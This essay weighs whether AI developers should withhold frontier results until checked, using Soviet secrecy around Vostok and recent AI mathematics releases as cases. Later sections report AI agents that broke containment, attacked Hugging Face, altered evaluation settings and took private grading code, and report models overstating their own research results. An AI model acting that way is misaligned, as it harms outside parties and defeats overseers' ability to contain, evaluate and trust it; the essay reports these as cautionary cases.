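# Should AI developers withhold frontier results until they are complete? The secret Vostok name as a model

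## What was secret about Vostok, and when it was announced

Vostok, Russian for "East", was the Soviet spacecraft that carried Yuri Gagarin once around the Earth on 12 April 1961, in the first human spaceflight. The Soviet state kept the name secret while its engineers built and tested the craft, and announced it on the day of the flight. Companies that develop artificial intelligence face a similar choice when one of their systems does something important that no earlier system could do. They can announce the result at once, hold it back until they have finished and checked it, tell a few outsiders first, or keep quiet. Is the Soviet practice a good model for them, and does the answer change when outsiders need the information to judge whether a system is safe?

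Whether Vostok is a good model depends partly on what the Soviet practice was. The authorities announced the flight, and the name with it, while Gagarin was still in orbit, not after he was safely home, as is commonly believed. Senior officials had proposed this about two weeks earlier, partly because strangers might have to rescue him. The Soviet Union did withhold information, in the sense of deliberately not disclosing it to some audience for some time. But it did not withhold until completion, the point at which a result is finished and checked, such as a landing with the pilot alive or a verified mathematical proof.

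### The history of the name

The name Vostok first belonged to a military project. Sergei Korolev, chief designer at the missile bureau OKB-1 outside Moscow, wanted to put a person in orbit, while the armed forces had more use for photographs of foreign territory. According to the historian Asif Siddiqi (2021), in *Declassified Sources on Gagarin*, Korolev wrote to the responsible minister in September 1958 and proposed a spy satellite with a human on board, to succeed an automatic one already under study. On 22 May 1959 the Central Committee of the Communist Party and the Council of Ministers approved "Object Vostok", the first Soviet reconnaissance satellite. Korolev made sure a slightly altered version could carry a pilot, and OKB-1 developed both. By the spring of 1960 its engineers were planning a Vostok 1 for testing, a Vostok 2 for photography and a Vostok 3 for a cosmonaut.

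The public knew the Vostok test craft by a different name. When the first one reached orbit on 15 May 1960, officials at the launch site could not decide what to call it in the press announcement. Korolev suggested *korabl* (ship), reasoning that there were already sea ships, river ships and air ships, so there could be space ships too. TASS, the Soviet state news agency, announced a Korabl-Sputnik, or "satellite-ship", and gave no sign that the flight was connected with sending up a person. Four more craft flew under that name by 25 March 1961, all with dogs aboard. Two further launches failed to reach orbit and got no public name.

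Not all of this vagueness was concealment. The Space Review's *Lies, damned lies, and cover stories*, an article on how both superpowers disguised their satellites, points out that the Soviet press had given the 1957 satellite no proper name either, calling it just the first artificial satellite of the Earth. The early Moon probes were "the first space rocket" and so on. The people running the programme were making up their conventions as they went. Vostok was the first official name they gave any spacecraft, so its appearance in April 1961 was a change of habit as well as the release of a secret.

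Soviet officials used the name Vostok in secret documents before it was announced. In a secret report of 10 November 1960, Ustinov (1960), *Report from D. Ustinov et al on Preparations for Two Test Flights*, asked the Central Committee for permission to launch two satellite-ships of the "Vostok-A type", and described them as preparation for the "Vostok-3A", which would carry a man. Other top-secret papers from the following spring use the name just as freely. Siddiqi therefore cannot be quite right when he writes, in a chapter of Andrews and Siddiqi (2011), *Into the Cosmos*, a collection on Soviet space culture, that the defence industry never put the real names of its products on paper. He says it used codes of numbers and letters instead, so that all written documents called the spacecraft "object 11F63" and its rocket "object 8K72K".

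The most likely explanation is that the codes were used in paperwork at the factories and design bureaus, where, as Siddiqi also notes, many workers had little or no idea what their part was for. Leaders who read Central Committee papers saw the name, and everybody else got a vague label. None of the surviving explanations is specific to the name, but there was an obvious reason not to hurry to publish it, since it was also the name of a spy satellite.

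The spy satellite was later renamed Zenit. Orbital Focus' *Zenit-2 Missions*, a launch list on a website of spaceflight records, says the name changed when the piloted and reconnaissance craft diverged in design. Another possible reason is that Gagarin had made the name Vostok too famous for a secret satellite, but there is little evidence for this. Soviet planners still treated the photographic craft as a variant of Vostok in September 1960, and the first Zenit-2 was launched on 11 December 1961, eight months after Gagarin's flight, so the name could have changed before or after the flight. Histories of the bureau mention a Zenit project from as early as 1958, which would count against the publicity explanation, though historians may be applying the later name to earlier work.

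The Space Review reports from declassified documents that in October 1961 officials decided to put the Zenit-2 satellite under the label Cosmos, which they had just created for a modest series of scientific satellites, and wrote down that the purpose was camouflage. Within a year, they had announced Vostok to the world under its real name and hidden Zenit-2 in a numbered series, though the two craft had a common ancestor.

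### The memo of 30 March 1961

The decision to publish is unusually well documented. *Report from D. Ustinov et al to the CPSU CC* (Ustinov, 1961) is a top-secret memo that eleven officials sent to the Central Committee on 30 March 1961. Ustinov, chairman of the Military-Industrial Commission, which ran the defence industries, signed first. The other signatories included Korolev, the commanders of the rocket forces and the air force, the vice-president of the Academy of Sciences and the first deputy chairman of the KGB. The officials reported that the craft and six cosmonauts were ready, and asked to launch a single-orbit flight between 10 and 20 April.

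They also proposed that TASS publish a first announcement as soon as data confirmed that the craft was in orbit, and a second after the cosmonaut had returned. They wanted TASS to publish an announcement too if the rocket fell short of the necessary speed and the craft came down in the ocean. They enclosed drafts and proposed that the announcements call the craft Vostok.

The choice of name was separate from the timing. Some of those planning the flight had wanted to call it the sixth Korabl-Sputnik. Mikhail Tikhonravov, one of the craft's designers, argued that such a momentous flight should not have a generic name, and Korolev agreed. An appeal for help in finding the craft would have worked equally well under either name. So the practical reasons in the memo explain why the authorities made an early announcement, while the wish for a fitting name explains why that announcement revealed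 the name Vostok.

Ustinov and the other signatories gave two reasons for announcing the flight as soon as the craft reached orbit. It would make it easier to organise a search and rescue quickly, and it would prevent a foreign country from declaring the cosmonaut a military spy.

The cosmonaut might need rescue because Vostok had one braking engine and no spare. If the engine failed, the planners were relying on drag from the thin upper air to bring the craft down from its low orbit within two to seven days. It could then land anywhere between 65 degrees north and 65 degrees south, a band that takes in nearly all of the inhabited world and most of its oceans. The cabin therefore held food and water for ten days, a portable kit for another three, a radio beacon for searchers and instructions for the cosmonaut in case he landed abroad or a foreign ship picked him up. Korolev also dreaded that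 the last stage of the rocket would cut out early and drop the cabin into the stormy sea off Cape Horn. In any of these cases foreigners would be best placed to help, but they would not be looking if they had never heard of the flight.

The worry that a cosmonaut would be taken for a spy was just as concrete. In May 1960 a Soviet missile had brought down the American pilot Francis Gary Powers in a U-2 reconnaissance aircraft, and a Soviet court had convicted him of espionage that August. A Soviet officer who landed unannounced in another country, after launching on a converted military missile, could expect similar treatment. The charge would not have been absurd, since his spacecraft shared its origins with a camera satellite. Out of much the same concern, an engineer painted the letters СССР, the Russian initials of the Soviet Union, on Gagarin's helmet on the day of the launch.

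Having a pilot aboard also ruled out the usual method of keeping hardware from foreigners, which was to destroy it. In the November 1960 report, Ustinov had described a device that would destroy the test craft 60 hours after launch if the descent system failed. The KGB's representative wanted a destruct system on the piloted craft as well, but everyone else at the meeting refused, and according to the March memo the craft had none. Once the authorities had accepted that the cabin might land intact in another country, they could protect much less by staying silent, and their silence could lead to the cosmonaut's death.

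On 3 April, the Presidium of the Central Committee, the inner circle of the Soviet leadership, approved both the launch and the draft announcement. The decision is recorded in the Wilson Center Digital Archive's *Excerpt from Minutes Nº 322 of the CC Presidium* (1961). The commission in charge of the launch could amend the announcement in light of the results, and the Military-Industrial Commission would publish it.

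The drafts went out to newsrooms beforehand to save time on the day. Yuri Mozzhorin, deputy director of a Defence Ministry research institute, wrote the texts and later described the arrangement in an account that Andrews and Siddiqi include. Radio, television and TASS each received three sealed envelopes: one for success, one for the death of the cosmonaut at launch or in orbit, and one for an emergency landing on foreign territory. On a signal, the newsrooms were to open the right envelope and destroy the other two.

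This is fairly strong evidence that the authorities meant to announce some kinds of failure. But the text announcing a death is known only from Mozzhorin's memory; the March memo mentions drafts only for reaching orbit, returning and falling short. Since the flight succeeded, nobody had to open the other envelopes. The plan departed from the silence that had followed earlier failed launches, and we can't know whether the leadership would have carried it out.

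### 12 April 1961

Khrushchev already knew the timetable the evening before the launch. Khrushchev (1961), in *Transcribed Notes Dictated by Nikita Khrushchev while at Pitsunda*, gave the launch time as 9:07 and was thinking about a government reception for the cosmonaut in Moscow. Others knew much less. As instructed, the cosmonauts had told their wives that the flight would be on 14 April, to spare them worry. At least one member of the cosmonaut team did not learn which of his colleagues was flying until after the launch.

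The main events of the morning, in Moscow time, were these:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 09:07 | Launch from Kazakhstan |
| 09:18 | Vostok reaches orbit |
| About 10:00 | Soviet radio broadcasts the first TASS announcement |
| 10:25 | The braking engine fires as Vostok passes over Africa |
| 10:53 or 10:55 | Landing near the Volga |

The time of the broadcast matters most here, and it needs some checking because some early Western accounts held that no confirmed announcement came during the flight. Rumours of a manned launch had been circulating in the West since 7 April, the photographs were fuzzy, and a closed state could write its own history. The TASS text, which Orbital Focus' *The flight of Vostok* reproduces, ends with the statement that the flight "is continuing in orbit", but this wording does not settle when it was broadcast. Mozzhorin had drafted the text in advance, and it would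 have read the same if an editor had held it until the landing.

Other evidence is better. A retelling of the day's news in the Macau Daily Times, which uses British Summer Time, puts the launch just after 7 and the first TASS announcement just before 8, or just before 10:00 in Moscow. By another reckoning, the radio announcer Yuri Levitan read the news 55 minutes after launch, at 10:02 Moscow time. The two accounts differ by only a few minutes, even though one uses a foreign clock, so a broadcast during the flight is hard to doubt, although the exact minute is uncertain. Gagarin's own report also fits. Before he had found a telephone, the farm workers who met him in the field where he landed told him that the radio was carrying news of the flight at that moment.

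The landing time is also slightly uncertain. History News Network's *Gagarin's Falsified Record* reports that the file Soviet officials submitted to register the flight as a world record gives 10:55. That makes the flight 108 minutes long, the figure in most books. More recent work puts the flight at 106 minutes and the landing at 10:53. Either way, the announcement came nearly an hour before the landing.

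The announcement also came before the most doubtful step, the return from orbit. To return, a craft has to brake at the right moment while pointing in the right direction, and two of the five Korabl-Sputniks had failed to do this. *Spacecraft Passenger Television from Laika to Gagarin* (1976), a once-secret article from an American intelligence journal, describes how the first of them turned the wrong way before firing its engine and climbed into a higher orbit, where it stayed for over five years. The third was lost on its return in December 1960 with two dogs aboard. The Soviet authorities told the world about Gagarin about 25 minutes before his craft attempted the same manoeuvre. If they had cared only about avoiding a public failure, they would have waited until it was over.

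The memo called for an immediate announcement, but the broadcast came about 40 minutes after Vostok reached orbit. Controllers first had to work out the orbit and telephone the figures to the newsrooms, and then TASS was inefficient. Meanwhile, the engineers at the launch site listened to their radios and wondered what had gone wrong. The delay would hardly have mattered if the craft had been stranded in orbit, but it might have if the cabin had been sinking off Cape Horn.

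According to the text reproduced by Orbital Focus, TASS announced the name of the craft, the name and rank of the pilot, the weight (4,725 kilograms without the last rocket stage), the low and high points of the orbit (175 and 302 kilometres) and the frequencies of the three radio transmitters. Foreign listeners with suitable equipment could therefore hear that something was in orbit. TASS did not identify the type of rocket, the launch site or any of the designers. It later issued bulletins on Gagarin's messages from over South America at 09:52 and over Africa at 10:15, and then reported that the engine had fired.

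American intelligence did not need the frequencies, because its analysts had spent the winter preparing to intercept the television pictures that Soviet craft sent down of their passengers. According to *Spacecraft Passenger Television from Laika to Gagarin*, Gagarin's face appeared on an American monitor while Vostok was still over Siberia, and the White House had the news within about a quarter of an hour. In a slower chronology, a station in Alaska picked up the signal 20 minutes after launch but could not make out a moving human figure until 38 minutes later, around the time of the broadcast announcing the flight or just after it. If the first account is right, the Soviet Union's main rival knew about the flight well before the Soviet public did.

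Secrecy may have kept flight data even from Gagarin. He asked a ground station in the Soviet Far East several times for the details of his orbit and got nothing useful. RussianSpaceWeb attributes this to ordinary controllers' apparent unwillingness to share even potentially life-saving data without their superiors' permission. But the controllers may not have had the figures yet, since ground control took about 25 minutes from launch to establish that the orbit was stable.

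### Why the Soviet authorities kept secrets

Andrews and Siddiqi quote the space journalist Yaroslav Golovanov, who said that secrecy was at first meant to stop anyone from overtaking the Soviet Union. Later, he said, when others had overtaken it, secrecy continued "so that no one knew that we had been overtaken". Siddiqi takes the half-joke seriously because it separates two purposes of secrecy that outsiders cannot tell apart, protecting a strength and hiding a weakness.

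The Soviet Union had an obvious reason to keep its strengths secret. Until the mid-1960s, OKB-1 worked mainly on intercontinental missiles, and the rocket that lifted Gagarin was a missile with an extra stage. A July 1955 decree ordered every workplace involved in rocketry to appoint a deputy director for secrecy and bring in KGB staff to help. Anything that revealed the rocket's power or the location of its launch pads would have helped an enemy plan for war, and few governments of the period would have published it.

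Siddiqi finds other, less respectable motives in the papers of Glavlit, the state censorship office. Censors were to keep out anything that might damage the country's reputation and to present a state without internal dissent, where party and government controlled ideas, technology and nature, and nothing happened by accident. They also protected Soviet claims to inventions by not revealing too much about how the inventions worked. Inside the industry, secrecy protected careers. Designers hid their plans or exaggerated their achievements to ministers and party leaders, safe from criticism by colleagues who might have known better.

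One well-documented case suggests that Soviet deception about the space programme was often aimed at Soviet citizens. To register Gagarin's flight as a record, Soviet officials had to state where it had started. The true site, Tyura-Tam in Kazakhstan, was a missile range, so two junior officers picked Baikonur, a town some 300 kilometres away, from a map. Western observers had worked out the real location by the 1960s, yet the Soviet media kept naming Baikonur for more than two decades. Siddiqi concludes that the deception served mainly to persuade Soviet citizens that their space programme was peaceful, unlike the American one.

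That seems plausible, but inertia would produce the same result. Nobody gains much by retracting an old official lie, and the censors had good reason to leave it alone. Mozzhorin, who later vetted nearly everything published about the programme, recalled that his group lived in fear of being punished for letting something out, and so usually refused permission even when the material looked harmless. When a disclosure can end an official's career and keeping an unnecessary secret does the official no harm, secrets accumulate whatever their original purpose. Siddiqi describes the tradition as self-sustaining.

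But the Soviet leadership wanted just as strongly to publicise the space programme, because it was the best evidence they had for their system. So they usually announced successes and published very little else about them. Two months after the flight, the state honoured 6,938 people for their part in it, and the press named seven of them, all high officials, but not Korolev.

### What is withheld, from whom, and until when

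The claim that "the Soviet Union kept Vostok secret until it worked" therefore conflates several things. Any case of withholding, in spaceflight or in AI, is easier to judge once we know what is withheld, from whom, and until when.

A developer can keep secret a project's existence, its name, a result, the method behind the result, access to what was built, or the failures along the way. For Vostok, these became public at very different times. The name is the part people remember, but it was among the least consequential of these secrets. It became public with the existence of the flight at about 10:00 on 12 April, and the safe return was announced soon after the landing. Access took years. Soviet and American officials agreed in 1964 to exhibit space hardware in each other's countries, but the question of showing a Vostok went up to the Politburo, and by Siddiqi's count the leadership took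 eighteen months to agree on what to display. Officials did not admit until 1971 that Gagarin had parachuted down separately from his cabin, or until 1986 that a trainee had died in an accident three weeks before the flight.

The same fact could be known to a minister, known to a machinist only as a code number, and unknown to a cosmonaut's wife, while an American analyst watched it on a screen. A policy meant to keep information from a rival may in practice keep it only from the public. Secrecy also need not last until the work is complete. The Soviet approach to the flight itself was closer to keeping it secret until outsiders might have to act.

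The same questions apply to AI developers. A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models of its time. Its developer can withhold its existence, its test results, how it was trained, access to it, or incidents in which it misbehaved, and can release any of these without the rest.

Internal deployment is a developer's use of a model for its own work before, or without, a public release. Vostok has no real counterpart to this. The spacecraft did nothing of consequence until it launched, when American receivers could pick up its signals. A company, however, can use a model internally for months before anyone outside has heard of it.

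An independent evaluator is a body outside the developer that tests models or examines the developer's safety claims. The Soviet programme had none; everyone who declared Vostok fit to fly worked for the state that wanted it flown. Where such evaluators exist, a developer can share information with them months before it tells the public, so it has an option besides secrecy and a public announcement.

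## The case for waiting until a result is finished and checked

The authorities announced Gagarin's flight while he was still in orbit, although in the popular version of the Vostok story the engineers keep quiet until the thing works. Keeping quiet until then could still be good advice. An AI developer who followed it would say nothing about a new result until it was complete and someone competent had checked it. An early claim may be wrong and is hard to take back, and in the meantime people make plans based on it.

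OpenAI provided an example in October 2025, when Kevin Weil, a vice-president there, posted that its model GPT-5 had solved ten problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős and made progress on eleven more. According to Particle.news' *OpenAI Retracts GPT-5 Erdős Breakthrough Claims After Backlash*, Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists the problems, replied that he marked a problem "open" when he knew of no solution. GPT-5 had found solutions that were already in the literature. OpenAI's researchers deleted or revised their posts, and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, called the episode embarrassing. Weil could probably have avoided the error by emailing Bloom before posting.

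People announcing a result in a specialised field of mathematics often can't tell whether it is right. In February 2026 OpenAI ran an internal model on First Proof, a set of ten unpublished research problems that leading mathematicians had chosen as a test for AI. eWeek's *OpenAI Just Solved 5 of 10 ‘Impossible’ Math Problems* reports that the company first claimed six solutions and then retracted one. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) notes that correctness in such fields is hard to establish without expert review.

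Retractions also spread more slowly than claims. Computing's *Publisher withdraws study claiming ChatGPT boosts learning* describes a May 2025 paper that reported that students benefited greatly from using ChatGPT. Other researchers had cited it hundreds of times before the publisher retracted it. But the paper had appeared in an academic journal, so somebody had presumably checked it before publication, and how much waiting for a check helps depends on how good the check is.

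False expectations are harder to document, though one case comes close. On 21 September 2026, OpenAI announced in a post titled *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* that a new internal model had resolved more than 100 long-standing open problems. It published the manuscripts fifteen days later. Until then, a doctoral student working on a well-known problem had no good way of finding out whether the model had resolved it, and so had reason to wonder whether to carry on.

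AGMAI, the advisory group in the title, is an independent panel of mathematicians. It asked the profession how companies should handle a case, evidently this one, in which OpenAI had announced many results without details, and it received over 600 replies. The first principle in AGMAI's *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026) is that companies should release significant results as soon as possible. Following it would also have spared the student, because the trouble arose when the claim came out before the evidence. A company can avoid that by delaying the claim or by releasing the evidence sooner.

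### The Olympiad dispute of 2025

The best-known dispute over waiting concerned the International Mathematical Olympiad, a yearly contest for school pupils. On 19 July 2025 OpenAI announced that an experimental model had solved five of that year's six problems and scored 35 points out of 42, enough for a gold medal. Three former medallists marked its answers for the company. Google DeepMind had the same score but announced it two days later, after the Olympiad's coordinators had marked its answers.

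Hassabis wrote at the time that DeepMind had respected the organisers' request that AI companies hold back their results until independent experts had verified them and the students had received their acclaim. Other people close to the contest said the organisers had asked companies to wait a full week after the closing ceremony. Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher, replied that OpenAI had talked to one organiser, who asked it only to wait until the ceremony ended, and that it had done so.

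Much of this was about courtesy to teenagers, which is a decent reason for a short delay but doesn't apply to most AI results. The argument about verification was stronger than the two-day gap suggests. Both companies scored 35, exactly the threshold for gold that year, so losing a single point would have dropped either to silver, and only the coordinators had the official marking scheme. However, OpenAI had published its model's answers, so anyone could mark them, and its score seems to have stood. By waiting, DeepMind gained a firmer claim to the same medal but missed most of the headlines.

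### 722 manuscripts at once

OpenAI's release of 6 October 2026 was a much larger trial of publishing results before anyone had checked them all. The company put 722 manuscripts by its unreleased model into a public repository, with full or partial solutions to 372 problems. According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the company used AGMAI's advice to decide how to release them, though AGMAI had also asked companies to stop testing advanced problems on private models.

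*OpenAI maths release* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, so it made progress on roughly one in eleven. Nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single agent, and a result took about three hours of computing on average. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that, by OpenAI's own classification, the model fully solved 63% of the 372 problems and settled special cases of another 27%.

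Some of the papers came with a proof in Lean, a programming language in which a person or a model can write an argument in enough detail for a computer to confirm every step. If Lean accepts a proof, its reasoning is almost certainly free of errors. Leech and his co-authors put the share with a complete Lean proof at 42% on 10 October, and the Xena Project, a blog about computer-checked mathematics, put it at about 45% in November. OpenAI warned that some of the remaining results could have problems, and promised to fix them quickly while keeping the earlier versions public.

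The first serious problem surfaced within a day. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) describes a sign error that invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that two others depended on. OpenAI withdrew all three on 7 October. By 10 October another 14 had needed repairs, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for frontier research. These 17 manuscripts are about 2% of the 722, but that figure includes only errors noticed in the first four days, when few people can have read many of the papers.

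A supporter of waiting would point out that a sign error is the kind of mistake Lean catches. Two months earlier OpenAI had published ten results, and its *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* reports that the model wrote a Lean proof for each. If the company had kept to that standard in October, it would have held back more than half of the manuscripts and probably would have had nothing to withdraw.

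On the other hand, one of the withdrawn manuscripts has the date 18 September in its file name. The company seems to have had it for eighteen days without noticing the error, which was then found within a day of publication. The timing suggests that an outside reader found it, though this isn't certain. When only a few dozen people can follow an argument, and most of them work elsewhere, publishing it may be the quickest way to have it checked. A developer who waits for a check has to say who will do it, and its own staff may not be able to.

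Waiting would also not have helped the mathematicians who objected to the release itself. The Association for Human Mathematics (AHM, 2026) called the publication of over 700 files at once "a demonstration of power". A company that holds its results until every one is ready will release them in larger batches, and with a model that can produce hundreds of papers in a few weeks, those batches will grow quickly.

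A formal proof checked by computer can help a good deal with correctness, but it doesn't settle every complaint about a result, such as the complaint that a company hasn't behaved as a scholar should. Scientific American's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* (2026) covers the reaction to the August batch. OpenAI replied that it took responsibility for the correctness of the results and would make small updates.

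### What the Yang–Mills committee found

On 26 October OpenAI tried a different procedure. It announced three more discoveries, including a proof that quantum Yang–Mills theory exists. This theory describes the particles that carry the strong nuclear force. Physicists had used it for half a century without a proof that its equations define anything consistent in four dimensions. Such a proof is half of one of the Millennium Prize problems, and the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars for each problem.

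OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* calls the company's manuscripts "a form of raw research data" and says the company asked outside experts to act as shepherds for them. For Yang–Mills, the shepherds were a committee of five senior researchers. Its chair, David Gross, shared a Nobel Prize for work on the strong force, and another member, Arthur Jaffe, had co-written the official description of the prize problem. The committee decided to withhold the proof while they checked it.

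AGMAI asked for its immediate release. On 27 October, theHigherGeometer (2026), a mathematics account on Mastodon, quoted the group's argument. OpenAI had said it was waiting for the Lean version to be complete, and now that it was, AGMAI saw no scientific reason for further delay.

The committee thought there was a case for waiting. On 3 November, Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) explained in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* that they were comparing the definitions and the problem statement in the Lean code with the ones that physicists and mathematicians normally use. Lean can't make this comparison. It confirms that a theorem follows from its definitions, but if those definitions describe something slightly different from Yang–Mills theory, Lean will accept a valid proof of the wrong theorem.

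In a further statement on 25 November, Douglas and colleagues reported that the formal theorem OpenAI had offered as the test of its claim was at first "a bit too weak" to establish that the theory it had constructed was Yang–Mills theory. They wrote stronger tests, which the submission passed. They also found that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier work its construction relies on.

The Lean check established that the reasoning was valid, and the committee established that the theorem was the one OpenAI had announced. When the October manuscripts came out, fewer than half had been formally checked for valid reasoning. Four days later, Leech and his co-authors wrote that nobody had yet confirmed, for any of the manuscripts, that the theorem proved was the one announced.

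The best evidence for waiting is that OpenAI announced slightly more than its formal theorem supported, even though it had a complete, computer-checked proof. It took specialists to notice the gap. If the submission had failed the stronger tests, the company would have had to retract a claim to half a Millennium Prize problem.

But OpenAI only partly waited. It announced the claim on 26 October, and the committee then held back the evidence, so for fifteen days nobody else could test it. *Après des semaines de frustration chez les mathématiciens, la preuve secrète d'OpenAI* (Lausson, 2026) describes weeks of frustration among mathematicians before the Lean proof appeared on 10 November, and even then part of the material was missing. A policy of waiting would have delayed the announcement too. TASS gave others a better means of checking in 1961, when it published Vostok's radio frequencies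 along with the news.

The committee's members, who had the most direct experience of why checking matters, thought a check before release was valuable and argued for a short, fixed hold, much as the preprint server arXiv keeps new papers for a few days while moderators examine them. But they did not think their experience entitled them to keep others waiting. They decided that a group that applies such a policy should not also set it, and that physicists had not yet discussed the policy openly. The committee chose to stop delaying releases until that discussion had taken place. On 25 November it released everything it still held, marked as unassessed, with a note of the problems it already knew about.

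### Models that overstate their own results

Proofs are easier to check because software such as Lean can do part of the work. Most claims about what a model has achieved have no equivalent tool, and when the model did the work, it usually also gives the first account of how it went.

In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, the research group Epoch AI (2026) found that two AI models overstated their own research results in their write-ups. Epoch had asked them to invent an AI training method as good as one that human researchers had recently found and that the models had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's improvement, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Epoch could detect the overstatement because it had the human method for comparison. A company exploring something new would have no such comparison, and could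 unintentionally mislead the public if it based an announcement on a model's write-up.

Two models and one task are limited evidence, and two newer models did better, though they already knew of the method. However common the fault is, somebody other than the model should repeat the measurement before a developer announces that its model has made a discovery. This usually takes days or weeks, so it supports a short delay much better than a long one.

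### Whether an ability is ever finished

The main weakness of waiting as a general policy seems to be that it is much harder to tell when a model's ability is finished than when a flight or a proof is.

It is hard to say when the model behind the October manuscripts was complete. OpenAI began training it on 28 August. By 21 September it had resolved the Navier–Stokes problem, a second Millennium Prize problem and more than 100 others. By 6 October there were results on 372 problems. Its mathematical ability could be called complete when it first solved a famous problem, when somebody checked the solution, when training stopped or when the company had no more problems to try. A developer who promises to disclose a model's ability "once it is complete" therefore commits to very little, because any of these dates would satisfy the promise.

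The end of training doesn't mark a finished result, because what a model can do still depends on how people use it. In a post about ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar interactive puzzles, OpenAI describes how two settings improved GPT-5.6's performance without changing the model itself. One kept the model's earlier reasoning available to it, and the other compressed the record of a long session. Success rates on open problems have also varied widely. Leech and colleagues contrast October's rate of roughly 9% with the 45% in an earlier OpenAI announcement. Neither figure is the model's final score. The earlier problems may have been easier, or the company may have used far more computing on each, as its earlier work had involved swarms of up to 10,000 agents.

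Waiting for completion works reasonably well for claims that a model can do something, because one verified success is enough to prove them. A claim that a model can't do something is never quite complete, since someone may later find a better prompt or tool. Outsiders need such claims to judge how dangerous a model is, but a developer who waited for completion would never publish them.

A developer might try to get round this by fixing a threshold in advance. It might decide that a model "can do research mathematics" once the model has solved five problems from an agreed list and outside experts have accepted the proofs. That would give a definite date, which is probably good enough for announcing a milestone. But the date would only mark when the company became confident, and the ability could affect other people well before then. The October model had been solving problems inside OpenAI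 for weeks by the time anyone outside could read a proof.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 a model did harm before it was released. OpenAI was testing how well its models could break into computer systems, using a large number of AI agents, which are programs that carry out long tasks on their own. Some of the agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models.

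METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, investigated and published its findings that August in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. It found that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from each other, had been communicating on an unsanctioned message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. Their main motive seemed to be learning how the evaluation was scored, more than stealing the answers. This finding is less certain than the numbers because it infers motives from records of what the agents did and wrote.

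OpenAI's own systems were not safe either. According to the company's account, which the writer Zvi Mowshowitz quoted in *AI #195* in November, five agents used the work of others to run commands on OpenAI's research computers on 19 July. They changed the evaluation's settings and retrieved its private grading code. OpenAI called the break-in a "warning shot". In November, California sued the company, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, the *Los Angeles Times* reported.

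Evaluation is part of the checking that a developer is supposed to finish before it says anything publicly. If OpenAI had followed the waiting policy strictly, it would have said nothing about these agents until the tests were over, and by then the agents had already attacked another company.

An earlier announcement might not have prevented the attack. OpenAI thought the agents were contained and had no particular reason to warn Hugging Face. If it had announced in June that it was testing agents with strong hacking skills, Hugging Face might have tightened its defences, or might have ignored one more such statement. The case for speaking is much clearer once an attack has begun. The victim can then look for the damage, and other companies can check whether the same agents have been in their systems. Neither can wait for the developer to finish its analysis.

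### Waiting for results, but not for hazards

Someone who favours waiting can accept all of this and narrow the rule. Developers would hold back discrete results, such as proofs, scientific discoveries and contest scores, until they had checked them. But they would report hazards early, even while the facts were incomplete, whether the hazard was an intrusion, a failure of containment, or an ability that could hurt people if it escaped control.

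The narrower rule is much more plausible, because mistakes do different harm in the two cases. If a company waits two weeks to announce a theorem, mathematicians lose two weeks. If it announces a false one, some of them waste about as much time finding the mistake. But a late warning can leave people exposed to an attack they could have stopped. False alarms also do harm, and people would soon ignore a developer that raised one every month, but a company can reduce that risk by saying how sure it is. AGMAI recommends something similar for proofs. Where a full Lean version would take unacceptably long, the company should publish anyway and state clearly how much of the proof it has formalised.

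The same piece of work can be both a result and a hazard. One of the fields in OpenAI's August batch was lattice cryptography, the mathematics behind many of the codes meant to withstand quantum computers. A theorem in that field could be of purely academic interest or could help an attacker find weaknesses in those codes. As far as anyone knows, each of the October manuscripts was harmless on its own. Taken together, they were evidence that OpenAI had a model far stronger at mathematics than anything it had released. A government or a rival's safety team might have wanted to know that as soon as the company did.

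A developer could report the ability promptly and hold the manuscripts until they are ready. OpenAI more or less did this on 21 September, which left mathematicians with a claim they could not examine. This would have worked better if the company had named the problems and given a date for the proofs, since neither requires a finished manuscript.

Under this rule, the developer also decides whether a new finding counts as an unfinished result that it can withhold. That decision was easy for the break-in at Hugging Face. It would be much harder for an ability that appeared once, in one test, and that the staff could not reproduce. A company with a product to launch could honestly call that result unfinished and keep it to itself for months.

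## The case for withholding results that could do harm

The rule that developers should report hazards early has an exception when the report itself could cause harm. If a model found a way into the software that runs hospitals, a detailed announcement would warn the hospitals but also show attackers how to get in. Checking the result first wouldn't make publishing it safer, since an attack that works is more dangerous than one that doesn't. People who favour secrecy for this reason want developers to wait until publishing would do more good than harm, which might be before the work is finished, long afterwards, or never.

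### How true information can do harm

In *Information Hazards*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2011) defines an information hazard as a risk that comes from spreading true information that may cause harm or help someone to cause it. The genetic sequence of a lethal virus is a data hazard, because the specific data are dangerous. An idea hazard comes from a general idea, even without details. For example, the idea that fission could power a bomb may have been all the guidance that a well-prepared team of physicists needed. Attention hazards can arise even from facts that anyone could look up, because someone who wants to do harm has countless methods to choose from, and experts who worry in public about one of them make the choice easier.

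An AI developer can create a hazard just by announcing what its model has done, even if it doesn't explain how. Bostrom points out that showing that something is possible makes others more likely to try to copy it and to succeed. But hiding it can backfire, because an adversary who notices the effort may conclude that the secret is valuable. His example is *Spycatcher*, a rather dull book that became a bestseller in the 1980s after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it.

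Bostrom thinks the best response to an information hazard is often to do nothing about it, rather than keep the information secret, because knowledge brings such large benefits. He also mentions the easily forgotten option of putting less effort into finding dangerous things out. An AI company has this option whenever it decides which problems to give its model.

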